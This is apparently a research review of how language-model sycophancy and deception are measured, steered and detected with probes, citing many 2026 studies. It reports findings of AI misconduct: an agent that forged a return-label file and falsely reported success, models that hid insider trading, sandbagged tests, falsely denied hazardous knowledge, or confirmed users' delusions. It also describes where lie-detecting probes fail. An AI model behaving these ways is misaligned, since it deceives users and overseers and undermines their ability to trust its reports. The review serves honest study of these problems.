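Gemini 1.5 Flash also wasn't consistently the least sycophantic. It validated posters who were in the wrong about as often as people did (−0.01), but on ordinary advice it scored 0.52, slightly above the average of 0.50. Qwen 2.5 7B did the opposite, with the lowest validation score on advice (0.29) and the second highest on posters in the wrong (0.71). Across all 11 models, the published validation scores on these two sets of items have a correlation of about −0.14, or about 0.29 without Qwen. Eleven models are too few to establish how the scores are related, but neither correlation suggests that one score could replace the other. GPT-5 had the lowest score for indirectness on advice and the highest for accepting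 questionable assumptions.

Rankings also go out of date. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested newer models on personal and workplace conflicts and ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least. Yet in the study described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often praised users excessively on moral-reasoning items.

### A sycophancy score that mostly measured knowledge

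Some tests may hardly measure deference. SycophancyEval, an older benchmark by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, separate from SycEval, includes factual questions in which the user suggests an answer. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the labels for these questions while testing Jev, a commercial model they used to detect alignment failures.

Guo and colleagues ran the questions on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. The benchmark's scoring counted any wrong answer as sycophantic, and it marked 123 of the model's 150 replies that way. They then compared each reply with the answer the model gave to the same question when the user offered no opinion. Only 15 replies had moved toward the user's suggestion, so at least 108 of the 123 flagged replies had not.

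This also distorted the evaluation of the detector. On the official labels, Jev had an AUC of 0.540, barely better than guessing, and giving it the correct answers raised this to 0.941. But when Guo and colleagues relabeled the replies by whether the answer had moved toward the user's suggestion, the same extra information lowered Jev's AUC from 0.712 to 0.288. The correct answers helped Jev detect wrong answers but made it worse than chance at detecting deference.

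A mitigation could benefit from the same flaw by accident. If developers gave Qwen3.5-2B a search engine, it would answer more questions correctly and its sycophancy score would fall, even if it deferred to users as often as before. The problem should be smaller for models that know nearly all the answers, because most of their errors would come from following the user's suggestion.

### Steering agreement and praise separately

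Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that a model could clearly answer. The model had to prefer the correct answer by a wide margin under several neutral wordings, and to give it in at least 80% of 50 attempts. If it then gave a wrong answer after a user had suggested it, ignorance was an unlikely explanation. They found and tested their steering directions in three steps:

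1. They wrote arithmetic problems and simple factual questions in which the user claims an answer, as in "I believe 18 − 12 = 5." A reply of 5 counts as sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6, a reply of 6 would count as genuine agreement. To create examples of sycophantic praise, they added a compliment such as "You are brilliant" before the answer, whether or not the answer was right.
2. They computed a direction for each behavior by the usual subtraction of averages, using the activations at the end of each reply.
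3. They steered the model along one direction at a time while it answered new questions, and measured how often all three behaviors occurred.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Early layers seem to represent only that the model is agreeing with the user, while later layers also represent whether the claim it agrees with is true. The praise direction stayed nearly at a right angle to both throughout.

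To measure side effects, Vennemeyer and colleagues divided the change in the behavior they were targeting by the largest change in either of the other two, then averaged this ratio across layers:

| Behavior steered | Qwen 30B | Qwen 4B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Sycophantic praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

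In Llama 8B, for example, steering praise changed the rate of praise about 37 times as much as it changed either kind of agreement. Steering remained selective even after the researchers removed from each direction anything it shared with the other two. This is good evidence that an intervention can change one behavior while barely affecting the others.

It is weaker evidence that steering is a good mitigation. The questions in the main experiment were so easy that the models almost never agreed with false claims, so the experiment showed that steering could selectively produce sycophantic agreement, not that it could reduce it. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested reduction on a harder set of questions based on TruthfulQA, where Qwen 30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of replies. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this rate by 4.5 percentage points and changed genuine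 agreement by only 0.2 points. The intervention was very selective but left about nine tenths of the failures in place.

The researchers also inserted the praise in these experiments themselves, and they counted any effusive compliment as sycophantic. A direction built from such examples may capture stock phrases like "What an insightful question" but not the judgment that a weak poem is a masterpiece. It is therefore still unknown whether inflated assessments of a user's work can be steered separately from agreement.

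Earlier researchers managed to steer "sycophancy" as if it were one thing because, according to Vennemeyer and colleagues, a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behavior in the mix. For example, if the directions for agreement and praise are equally long and at right angles, their average has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so subtracting it reduces both behaviors. A team that saw both rates fall could truthfully report that its method worked on both, but would be wrong to infer that the model has a single mechanism for sycophancy.

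### Facts and opinions

Agreement may itself have separable parts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared factual sycophancy, in which a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it, with opinion sycophancy, in which a model stays neutral and then adopts the user's opinion. They wrote the opening of each conversation with GPT-5-mini, added a line of pushback from the user, and let the model under study reply. GPT-5 labeled the conversations, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample.

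They trained one probe on each subtype and tested it on both. They trained a third probe on a mixture of the two. The table shows the average AUCs.

| Model and test set | Trained on facts | Trained on opinions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

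A probe developed on factual sycophancy in Gemma also seems to detect opinion sycophancy, since its AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.91. The same procedure in Llama gives a probe that works well on facts but is not much better than guessing on opinions. So evidence that the method transfers from factual to opinion sycophancy in one model doesn't establish that it will in another.

Steering gave a similar picture. In Gemma, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either one could change the rate of either subtype by more than 60 percentage points. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. Each direction had a smaller effect on the other subtype than on its own:

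| Subtype measured in Llama | Change from its own direction | Change from the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | 22 points | 11 points |
| Opinion sycophancy | 59 points | 19 points |

The conference abstract for *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* describes such distinct representations as "causally interfering". Interference would be a serious problem for a mitigation, because suppressing one subtype could strengthen the other. A cosine similarity of −0.11 allows for slight interference, but it means the representations are nearly orthogonal, and the main results show weak transfer more clearly than interference. Baez and colleagues also warn that their examples may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, despite controls for topic, length and phrasing. Such differences could make the two subtypes look more distinct than they are.

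In the last column of the probe table, a single probe trained on both subtypes did as well on each as a specialized probe, even in Llama. Steering with a single direction built from both subtypes also worked, though less well. It reduced Llama's factual sycophancy to 11% and its opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies stopped fitting either label. Using two directions with separate strengths reduced them to 9% and 7%. Distinct representations therefore don't always require distinct fixes, but they make it risky to assume that a fix developed on one subtype covers the other.

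### Separate directions and separate causes

Behaviors with separate directions can still share a cause. A lamp and a radio on the same household circuit have separate switches, so turning off the lamp doesn't affect the radio, but a blown fuse would turn off both. Steering, like flipping one switch, can show that one behavior continues when researchers suppress another at a certain point in the model, but it can't show whether the same training produced both.

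The angle between two directions is even weaker evidence, because a model's activations have thousands of dimensions and two random directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Vennemeyer and colleagues recognize that geometry alone doesn't establish independence, so they also tested steering.

Testing a model at successive stages of its training gives more direct evidence about causes. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from each stage. After pretraining, the models go through instruction tuning, in which they learn from example requests and replies. Preference training then teaches them to favor replies that people or other models have rated more highly.

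Yang and colleagues used versions of three tests. One measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after a rebuttal, as in SycEval. The second measured how often it shared the opinions of a user who had described their background and beliefs. The third was ELEPHANT, this time without subtracting the human rate. These are the average rates across the three models:

| Test | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Final model |
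|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.1% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 92.9% |
| Social sycophancy | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.4% |

Between pretraining and the end of instruction tuning, all three models became less likely to abandon correct answers and more likely to be sycophantic in the other two ways. A developer could say this training reduced sycophancy or sharply increased it, depending on which test they ran.

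The fall in the first row may overstate the drop in deference. Models that have only been through pretraining often produce malformed replies, so some of their changed answers may reflect general instability instead. SmolLM3 also had an additional training stage before instruction tuning. Its rate was 24.5% after that stage and rose to 53.4% after instruction tuning, so instruction tuning made the problem worse in that model. The increases in social sycophancy are more consistent, and most of them came from instruction tuning.

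These results challenge the view of most experts in Ye and colleagues' survey that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. Every model's sycophancy score after instruction tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in shared opinions, 11.7 points, came from a stage after preference training that rewards answers that can be checked automatically.

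The experts could still be partly right. Developers often generate instruction-tuning examples with larger models already trained on human preferences, so those preferences may already influence a model during instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence and that larger models may behave differently.

Preference data may also encourage some kinds of sycophancy but not others. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice in three preference-training datasets. The preferred replies validated the user more often (38% against 33%) and were more often indirect (58% against 54%), but they accepted the user's framing about equally often (18% against 19%). This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that validation and indirectness rose sharply during instruction tuning, while acceptance of questionable assumptions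 was already high after pretraining and changed little in most of the models. Cleaning up the preference data might therefore reduce validation but have almost no effect on how often models accept the user's framing.

### From stated beliefs to social sycophancy

Many early mitigations dealt with beliefs that users state openly. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned models on simple generated examples in which a user gives an opinion about a claim, and the correct response depends only on whether the claim is true. The title of their paper, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, refers to sycophancy in general. Their tests covered opinion questions and incorrect sums, both of which involve a user's stated position, so the results provide no evidence about praise or emotional validation.

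Cheng and colleagues tested several mitigations on social sycophancy, including two that other researchers had already used against sycophancy toward openly stated beliefs. One of these rewrites the user's message in the third person. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some support, finding that models defer more to "I believe" than to "They believe". In Cheng and colleagues' test, the fix reduced only some parts of social sycophancy. When they rewrote posts by people in the wrong, GPT-4o's validation score fell from 0.76 to 0.32 and its indirectness score from 0.87 to 0.43, but its framing score rose from 0.34 to 0.41. Two Llama models also accepted the poster's framing more often.

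The other borrowed method was Inference-Time Intervention, the steering technique that Kenneth Li and colleagues developed with TruthfulQA. It had little effect on advice from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose validation score went from 0.59 to 0.56. The steered 70-billion-parameter model scored much lower than the ordinary one on validation (0.18 against 0.56), somewhat lower on indirectness (0.55 against 0.73), and about the same on framing (0.28 against 0.30). It also accepted questionable assumptions more often (0.40 against 0.31). The steered and ordinary models may be based on different versions of Llama, so the small differences mean little.

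*ELEPHANT* concludes in its mitigations section that the method may be effective for larger open models, but says in its discussion that existing mitigations for factual sycophancy, including this one, don't effectively address social sycophancy. Both statements are too broad. For the larger model, the average of the three advice scores fell by more than a third, from 0.53 to 0.34, but almost all of the drop came from validation and indirectness.

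Direct instructions had erratic effects. Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating, less indirect and so on "when it is appropriate to do so". GPT-4o became far more direct than human advisers but also more validating, and its validation score on advice rose from 0.56 to 0.71. On the statements with questionable assumptions, it accepted the user's framing in about 98% of replies, up from 84%. With the same kind of instruction, the larger Llama model's rate fell from 81% to zero. Neither model seems to have judged when a challenge was appropriate.

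Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives reduced its acceptance of the user's framing on all three sets of items. Its scores fell below the baseline on advice requests and questionable assumptions. This may still be a poor fix, because people who write about a painful personal problem may not want a reply that argues both sides.

### When training against one behavior reduces another

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Llama model with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. They made one version each to reduce validation, indirectness and framing, and a fourth to reduce all three. Where people had validated the user, the training favored validation too, so the aim was to match human replies, not to eliminate warmth. The table shows their scores, with 0 as the target. The trained models' scores come only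 from held-out items, while the ordinary model's come from the full sets.

| Version of Llama 8B | Validation, advice | Indirectness, advice | Framing, advice | Framing, assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Trained against validation | −0.12 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Trained against indirectness | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Trained against framing | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
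| Trained against all three | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.19 | −0.15 |

Training against indirectness also nearly eliminated excess validation, and training against validation halved the indirectness score. These two subtypes respond to the same fix, even though ELEPHANT scores them separately. Training against framing, the acceptance of questionable assumptions, failed to fix that behavior, which fell further when the researchers trained the model against validation.

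So a fix can transfer to a subtype that nobody targeted and fail on the one it was built for. Knowing which subtype the training examples came from isn't enough to predict what the fix will change. Targeting everything at once also has a drawback, since the combined version's validation score (0.38) was much worse than the scores of the versions trained only against validation or only against indirectness.

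The results for moral sycophancy are harder to use. Cheng and colleagues asked the models to say only whether the poster was in the wrong, and counted a failure when a model cleared both parties to a conflict. The versions trained against framing and against all three behaviors scored a perfect 0.00, but both gave no verdict on most posts. The version trained against indirectness did answer. Its advice had become more direct, but its judgments were no more consistent, and it cleared both parties in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

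### Validation and framing in distress and delusion

A fix that misses framing is a problem in some situations but not others. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, compared two situations in which a chatbot might be too accommodating. They had a language model play 30 invented people whose distress grew over a 16-turn conversation until they disclosed a risk of harm to themselves or others. Each person had two versions, one of which also held a delusion, such as that the chatbot was sentient. The researchers ran these conversations with six chatbots and scored every reply.

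The chatbots recognized distress at similar rates whether or not the user was also delusional, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct delusional users toward help. These failures were associated with the chatbot's growing acceptance of the user's premises, not with how much it validated the user's emotions.

An example suggests why accepting what a user says can have different effects. If a distressed user says that they haven't slept for a week, a chatbot that takes this at face value has a reason to suggest seeing a doctor. If the user adds that medical treatment is part of a conspiracy, a chatbot that accepts this too no longer has that reason. In both cases, it could acknowledge that the person is frightened and exhausted without endorsing the conspiracy claim. Clinical guidance on psychosis recommends much the same approach, validating the distress but not the belief.

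When the user was delusional, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree, compared with 53–61% of replies from the three smallest open models. The contrast between accepting premises and validating emotions is less certain than the overall safety failure, because human annotators agreed well about whether a reply confirmed a delusion or directed the user to help, but much less about whether it validated the user's emotions. A noisier measure tends to show a weaker relationship with safety even if the true relationship is just as strong.

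Aquilina and colleagues then had the chatbot assess the user's distress before replying. This made replies safer when the user was only distressed, but the benefit disappeared when the user was also delusional. Having the chatbot assess whether the user held delusional beliefs, and then draft guidance on how to respond, reduced confirmation of delusions. However, the chatbot still directed delusional users to help less often than users without delusions. The method also depended on the chatbot recognizing the delusion, which the most vulnerable models did unreliably.

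## Deception: kinds of lies and the reach of detectors and training

Sycophancy researchers mostly disagree about which behaviors count as sycophancy. Deception researchers also disagree about whether an output is deceptive because it is false, because of what the model believes, or because of the goal it serves.

### False, insincere or strategic

Suppose a travel site's chatbot tells a customer that a hotel has a pool. If the hotel has no pool but the site's records wrongly list one, the chatbot is only mistaken. If the records list the hotel as having no pool, the answer is a lie as most lie-detection research defines the term, because it contradicts what the chatbot has reason to believe. It would still be a lie if the hotel had opened a pool that morning, making the answer true.

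The used-car dealer's chatbot in the earlier example, which mentioned the new tires but not the flood, misled the buyer without lying. If it chose those statements because they would help sell the car, the deception was also strategic.

A fact-checker would catch the mistake and the ordinary lie but miss the lie that happened to be true. Comparing the answers with the records would catch both lies, but neither method would catch the car dealer's chatbot.

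A definition based on belief requires a way to tell what a model believes. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, follow a common convention in taking a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. Strategic deception is harder to establish. Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. They also expect the remedies to differ. Better training signals may reduce misleading output that arises as a side effect of training, whereas strategic deception may require limits on a system's objectives. If so, stopping a model from inventing citations gives little reason to expect less strategic deception.

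### Which kinds the tests cover

Shi and colleagues also sort deception by mechanism. Fabrication asserts something false, and omission leaves out something relevant. Pragmatic distortion uses true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis, as in the remark about the car's new tires. They separately sort deception by what the output misrepresents, such as the outside world or the model's confidence, reasoning, sources or abilities.

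All 50 benchmarks they classified with this scheme tested fabrication, but only 18% tested omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, though none made it a main focus. One was ELEPHANT, the social sycophancy benchmark, which qualifies because a model can affirm a user's framing without stating a falsehood. Most of the benchmarks (76%) dealt with deception of users, 16% with deception of the people or systems evaluating a model, and 6% with deception of its developers or training process.

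Fabrication is the easiest mechanism to score, because the researcher only needs to know the truth. Scoring omission requires deciding what the model should have mentioned, and scoring distortion requires judging what a reader would infer. Shi and colleagues suggest building parallel versions of factual benchmarks to check whether a model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly. Without such tests, a developer could run a method on dozens of deception benchmarks and still learn almost nothing about its effect on true but misleading answers.

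### Separating dishonesty from error

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. A "pressure prompt" first gives the model a reason to lie about some proposition. The researchers then ask about the same proposition three times without pressure. If the three answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model counts as honest if its statement under pressure matches that belief, and as accurate if the belief matches the facts.

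A model that holds a false belief and repeats it under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. Training a model on more facts could raise its accuracy without making it more honest. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has "no belief" and can't be lying, so the chatbot that gave a different opening year for the library each time would not count toward the honesty score.

MASK has over 1,500 examples in six categories. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists these as widely known facts, facts supplied in the model's instructions, doubling down on an earlier falsehood, made-up statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods, and writing disinformation on request. All six test whether the model will produce something false, so a good MASK score provides little evidence about omission or distortion.

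Two benchmarks from October 2026 draw a similar distinction for models doing work tasks. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion.

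Another model judged each agent's report by comparing it with a log of what the agent had done and seen. Zhang and colleagues ask only whether the report materially misleads the user given what the agent had already observed, and make no claim about the agent's intent. The judge counted a tool's result as observed only from the following turn, so a report written before the agent saw a bad result didn't count as deceptive. Neither did a report that admitted the agent's failure.

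The benchmark puts agents under pressure in 477 task variants, for example through a notice that claims authority or a corrupted file. Among the runs the judge could decide, the deception rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge assigned a type to 414 deceptive runs across the nine models. Of these, 343 (83%) were explicit false claims, 69 were concealment and two were equivocation, meaning evasive or downplaying language. Equivocation may be rare, or the judge may have found it harder to establish than a false claim that the log contradicts.

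The other benchmark, *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tests models on software engineering. Its "active" scenarios contain impossible requests, such as proving from a few tests that a program has no defects. Each model wrote its reasoning and its final answer separately. A reply counted as deceptive if the reasoning recognized the problem but the answer presented the goal as achievable. If the model never noticed the problem, the reply counted as hallucination or a capability failure.

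Across seven models, 49.88% of the replies were deceptive and 2.02% were errors. The split depends on models writing down what they notice, so a reply from a model that recognized the problem without mentioning it would be counted as an error. A judge model applied the labels and matched human labels on 46 of 50 active replies.

The "passive" scenarios instead test whether a model helps its user mislead other people, for instance by writing that a failed software release succeeded. GPT-5.5 was deceptive in 2.50% of active scenarios but 44.17% of passive ones, a difference that a single deception rate of about 23% would hide.

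### How an instruction-pair probe learns

Benchmarks like these need a record of the truth, the model's beliefs or its actions. A probe that could recognize deception from activations alone would be useful where no such record exists. One widely used kind, the instruction-pair probe, learns from ordinary facts:

1. Researchers take about 200 simple factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
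2. They insert each statement as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. They record the activations as the model processes the reply, but leave out its last five tokens (words or word fragments), so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. They fit weights that best predict which instruction the model received.

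Because the reply is the same in both cases, the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction changed inside the model. The probe's developers hope this change is an intention to deceive, but it could also be something like playing a character.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published this version of the method in 2025 and reported AUCs above 0.96 in scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test. Those results were encouraging because the probe's training data included neither behavior. In later tests, the probe also flagged fiction and role-play.

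### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-pair probes on ten deception datasets using a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe had a mean AUC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince the user of something false, but only 0.374 on MASK's known-facts set, where it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

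In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. It gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

They found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. So they wrote new pairs of instructions, including pairs for 16 kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best single probe raised the mean AUC to 0.721, and using the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On MASK's known facts, a probe based on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, up from 0.374.

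Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should choose probes to suit the kinds of deception that worry them most. However, the 0.797 AUC comes from running every probe on each dataset and reporting the best score, which favors lucky results. If 16 equally good probes had independent random errors in their AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would beat the average by about 0.05 through luck alone, nearly half of the 0.108 improvement over the standard probe.

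Luck doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The researchers split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. On MASK's known facts, the same probe ranked first in nine of ten splits. So some wordings do work better on some datasets, but a developer would need labeled lies of the right kind to find out which.

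To test whether the kind of deception could guide the choice of probe in advance, the researchers generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe ranked in the top three on its own kind in eight cases, compared with three expected by chance. Matching therefore helps, but in the other eight cases at least three other probes did better. The matching probe also beat the standard one in 12 of the 16 cases.

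Several of these datasets were easy for many probes. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent, not just their own kind of deception. Six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave scores that correlated at 0.84 or more. The results therefore support the title's claim, that no single probe worked well everywhere, more strongly than they support having a separate probe for each kind of deception.

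Probes trained instead on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of ten cases. The activations did differ between lies and honest answers, but probes trained on instructions often missed the difference. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from quirks of the individual datasets.

### What Liars' Bench exposed

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test lie detectors on a wider range of lies. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, divided into seven datasets. Some lies follow an instruction to deceive. Others come from a model that hides insider trading, or from one that researchers fine-tuned to deny knowing the user's gender.

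Instruction-pair probes were near chance on most datasets when researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. The hardest lies to detect were false denials of knowledge, in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, though it has been shown to know it. On these lies, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.12 in Llama 3.3 70B. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it missed these lies too, because the transcripts don't show what the lying model knows. Only a probe trained on the benchmark's own lies detected them.

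Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained a probe on direct fabrications and tested it on four of the datasets. The table shows the probe's AUCs at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1. The last column is for a probe trained on other examples from the same dataset. That probe reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the model was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | Earlier layer | Later layer | Trained on the same dataset, later layer |
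|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a false answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Reversing the later-layer probe's scores would raise its AUC on denials of hazardous knowledge from 0.13 to 0.87, but lower its AUC on the model's false claims about itself from 0.84 to 0.16. No single threshold or change of sign would make the probe work for both kinds of lie.

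More training data of the same kind doesn't help probes detect other kinds of lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on lies that models were instructed to tell. With the most data and the fullest access to activations, the average AUC was 0.99 for new lies of the same kind but 0.67 for other kinds. Scores on the other kinds held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then tended to fall, even as scores on the original kind kept rising. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have been learning details specific to instructed lies.

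It is less clear whether more varied training data helps. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of the three, and the mixture was never the best choice. But in Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama, probes trained on several datasets had an average AUC of 0.850 on the dataset left out, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Those datasets differed in why the model lied as well as in the form of the lie, which may explain why variety helped.

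### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Developers care most about models that deceive without being told to, but examples are much easier to collect by instructing a model to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. The model received a fact and a related question. In the instructed version, the prompt included an instruction to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous version, the scenario gave the model only an incentive to deceive.

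A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUC of 0.918 at best, which is high enough that a developer who reported only this figure could reasonably say that the probe transfers. But when Luikham used probes to classify each reply as fabrication, omission or honest, those trained on instructed examples correctly identified just 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. They labeled 99.5% of honest replies correctly, mostly because they labeled nearly everything honest.

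Steering showed the opposite pattern. Luikham computed directions from both kinds of deception and subtracted them while the model answered. A judge model scored how deceptive the replies were from 0 to 100:

| Replies | Without steering | Steered with instructed direction | Steered with spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
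| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Steering with directions from instructed deception reduced spontaneous omission almost as much as steering with directions from spontaneous omission. In this model, instructed examples were less useful for building a detector but worked well for steering. The steering directions worked best when computed at the end of the prompt, where probes could detect almost no sign of spontaneous deception. So how well a method detects deception is poor evidence about how well it reduces it, even for the same kind of deception.

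These results come from one model and scenarios that another model wrote. Spontaneous fabrication was rare even without steering, and the judge sometimes counted harmless gaps as omissions. Luikham also planned to study pragmatic distortion but struggled to get the model to produce it spontaneously, which may be another reason so few benchmarks cover it.

### Role-play and a repaired probe

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They tested whether eight published probes could tell the characters' false answers from the models' usual true ones. Most did well at first, but they could have succeeded just by recognizing the instruction to play a character, since only the false answers came with one.

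The researchers therefore inserted the true answers after the same role-play instructions. In Llama 3.3 70B, the standard instruction-pair probe's AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Another probe, from *Did you lie?* (2026), reads the activations at the model's answer to a question about whether it has just lied. That probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

They then looked for the cause. In one test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction, while a wrong answer followed it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored far below 0.5, meaning they rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The probes seemed to have learned to associate truth with following instructions, because the two usually went together in their training data.

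Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe whose training data broke this link. The data included ordinary true and false statements, as well as questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly. The new probe's AUC was 0.976 in the role-play test with matching instructions, and it never fell below 0.900 in any of the three models. Its perfect scores on the tests for misleading cues are less impressive, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those cues. But the training data contained no role-play, so the probe did generalize to a kind of falsehood it had not seen.

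That is still not a general lie detector. The role-play test uses yes-or-no facts, so it doesn't test for omissions or denials of knowledge. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up-question probe did nearly perfectly on all the tests for misleading cues but scored 0.171 on role-play. The researchers conclude that there are probably other misleading cues they haven't found.

The test also depends on its definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even when the user asked for the character. They chose this definition because the falsehood may do similar harm either way. Natarajan and colleagues, however, count alarms about harmless role-play as errors, so a probe that fully met one team's standard would fall short of the other's.

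### Lies about what the model knows

The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't. In the hardest Liars' Bench dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were false denials of knowledge, whereas most of its honest replies claimed knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916. A detector could therefore score well on this dataset without being able to tell a false denial from an honest one.

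Their own method had this problem. They had models play honest and deceptive characters, including some who denied knowledge they had, and computed a direction from the difference between the two. One version flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials. When they compared only replies with identical wording, the directions based on characters did no better in Llama than the best of 1,000 random directions typically did.

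So they computed a direction from knowledge itself. They asked each model questions it could answer and questions nobody could, and inserted the same denial after all of them. They then tested whether the difference in activations separated lies from honest denials with the same or nearly the same wording:

| Model | AUC of the knowledge direction | Upper end of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|
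| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The method worked in Llama and Mistral, barely worked in Qwen and failed in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Even the successes are uncertain, because the lies and honest denials were answers to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the difference in subject. The method also did poorly on some other kinds of lies, with an AUC of 0.277 for instructed deception in Gemma.

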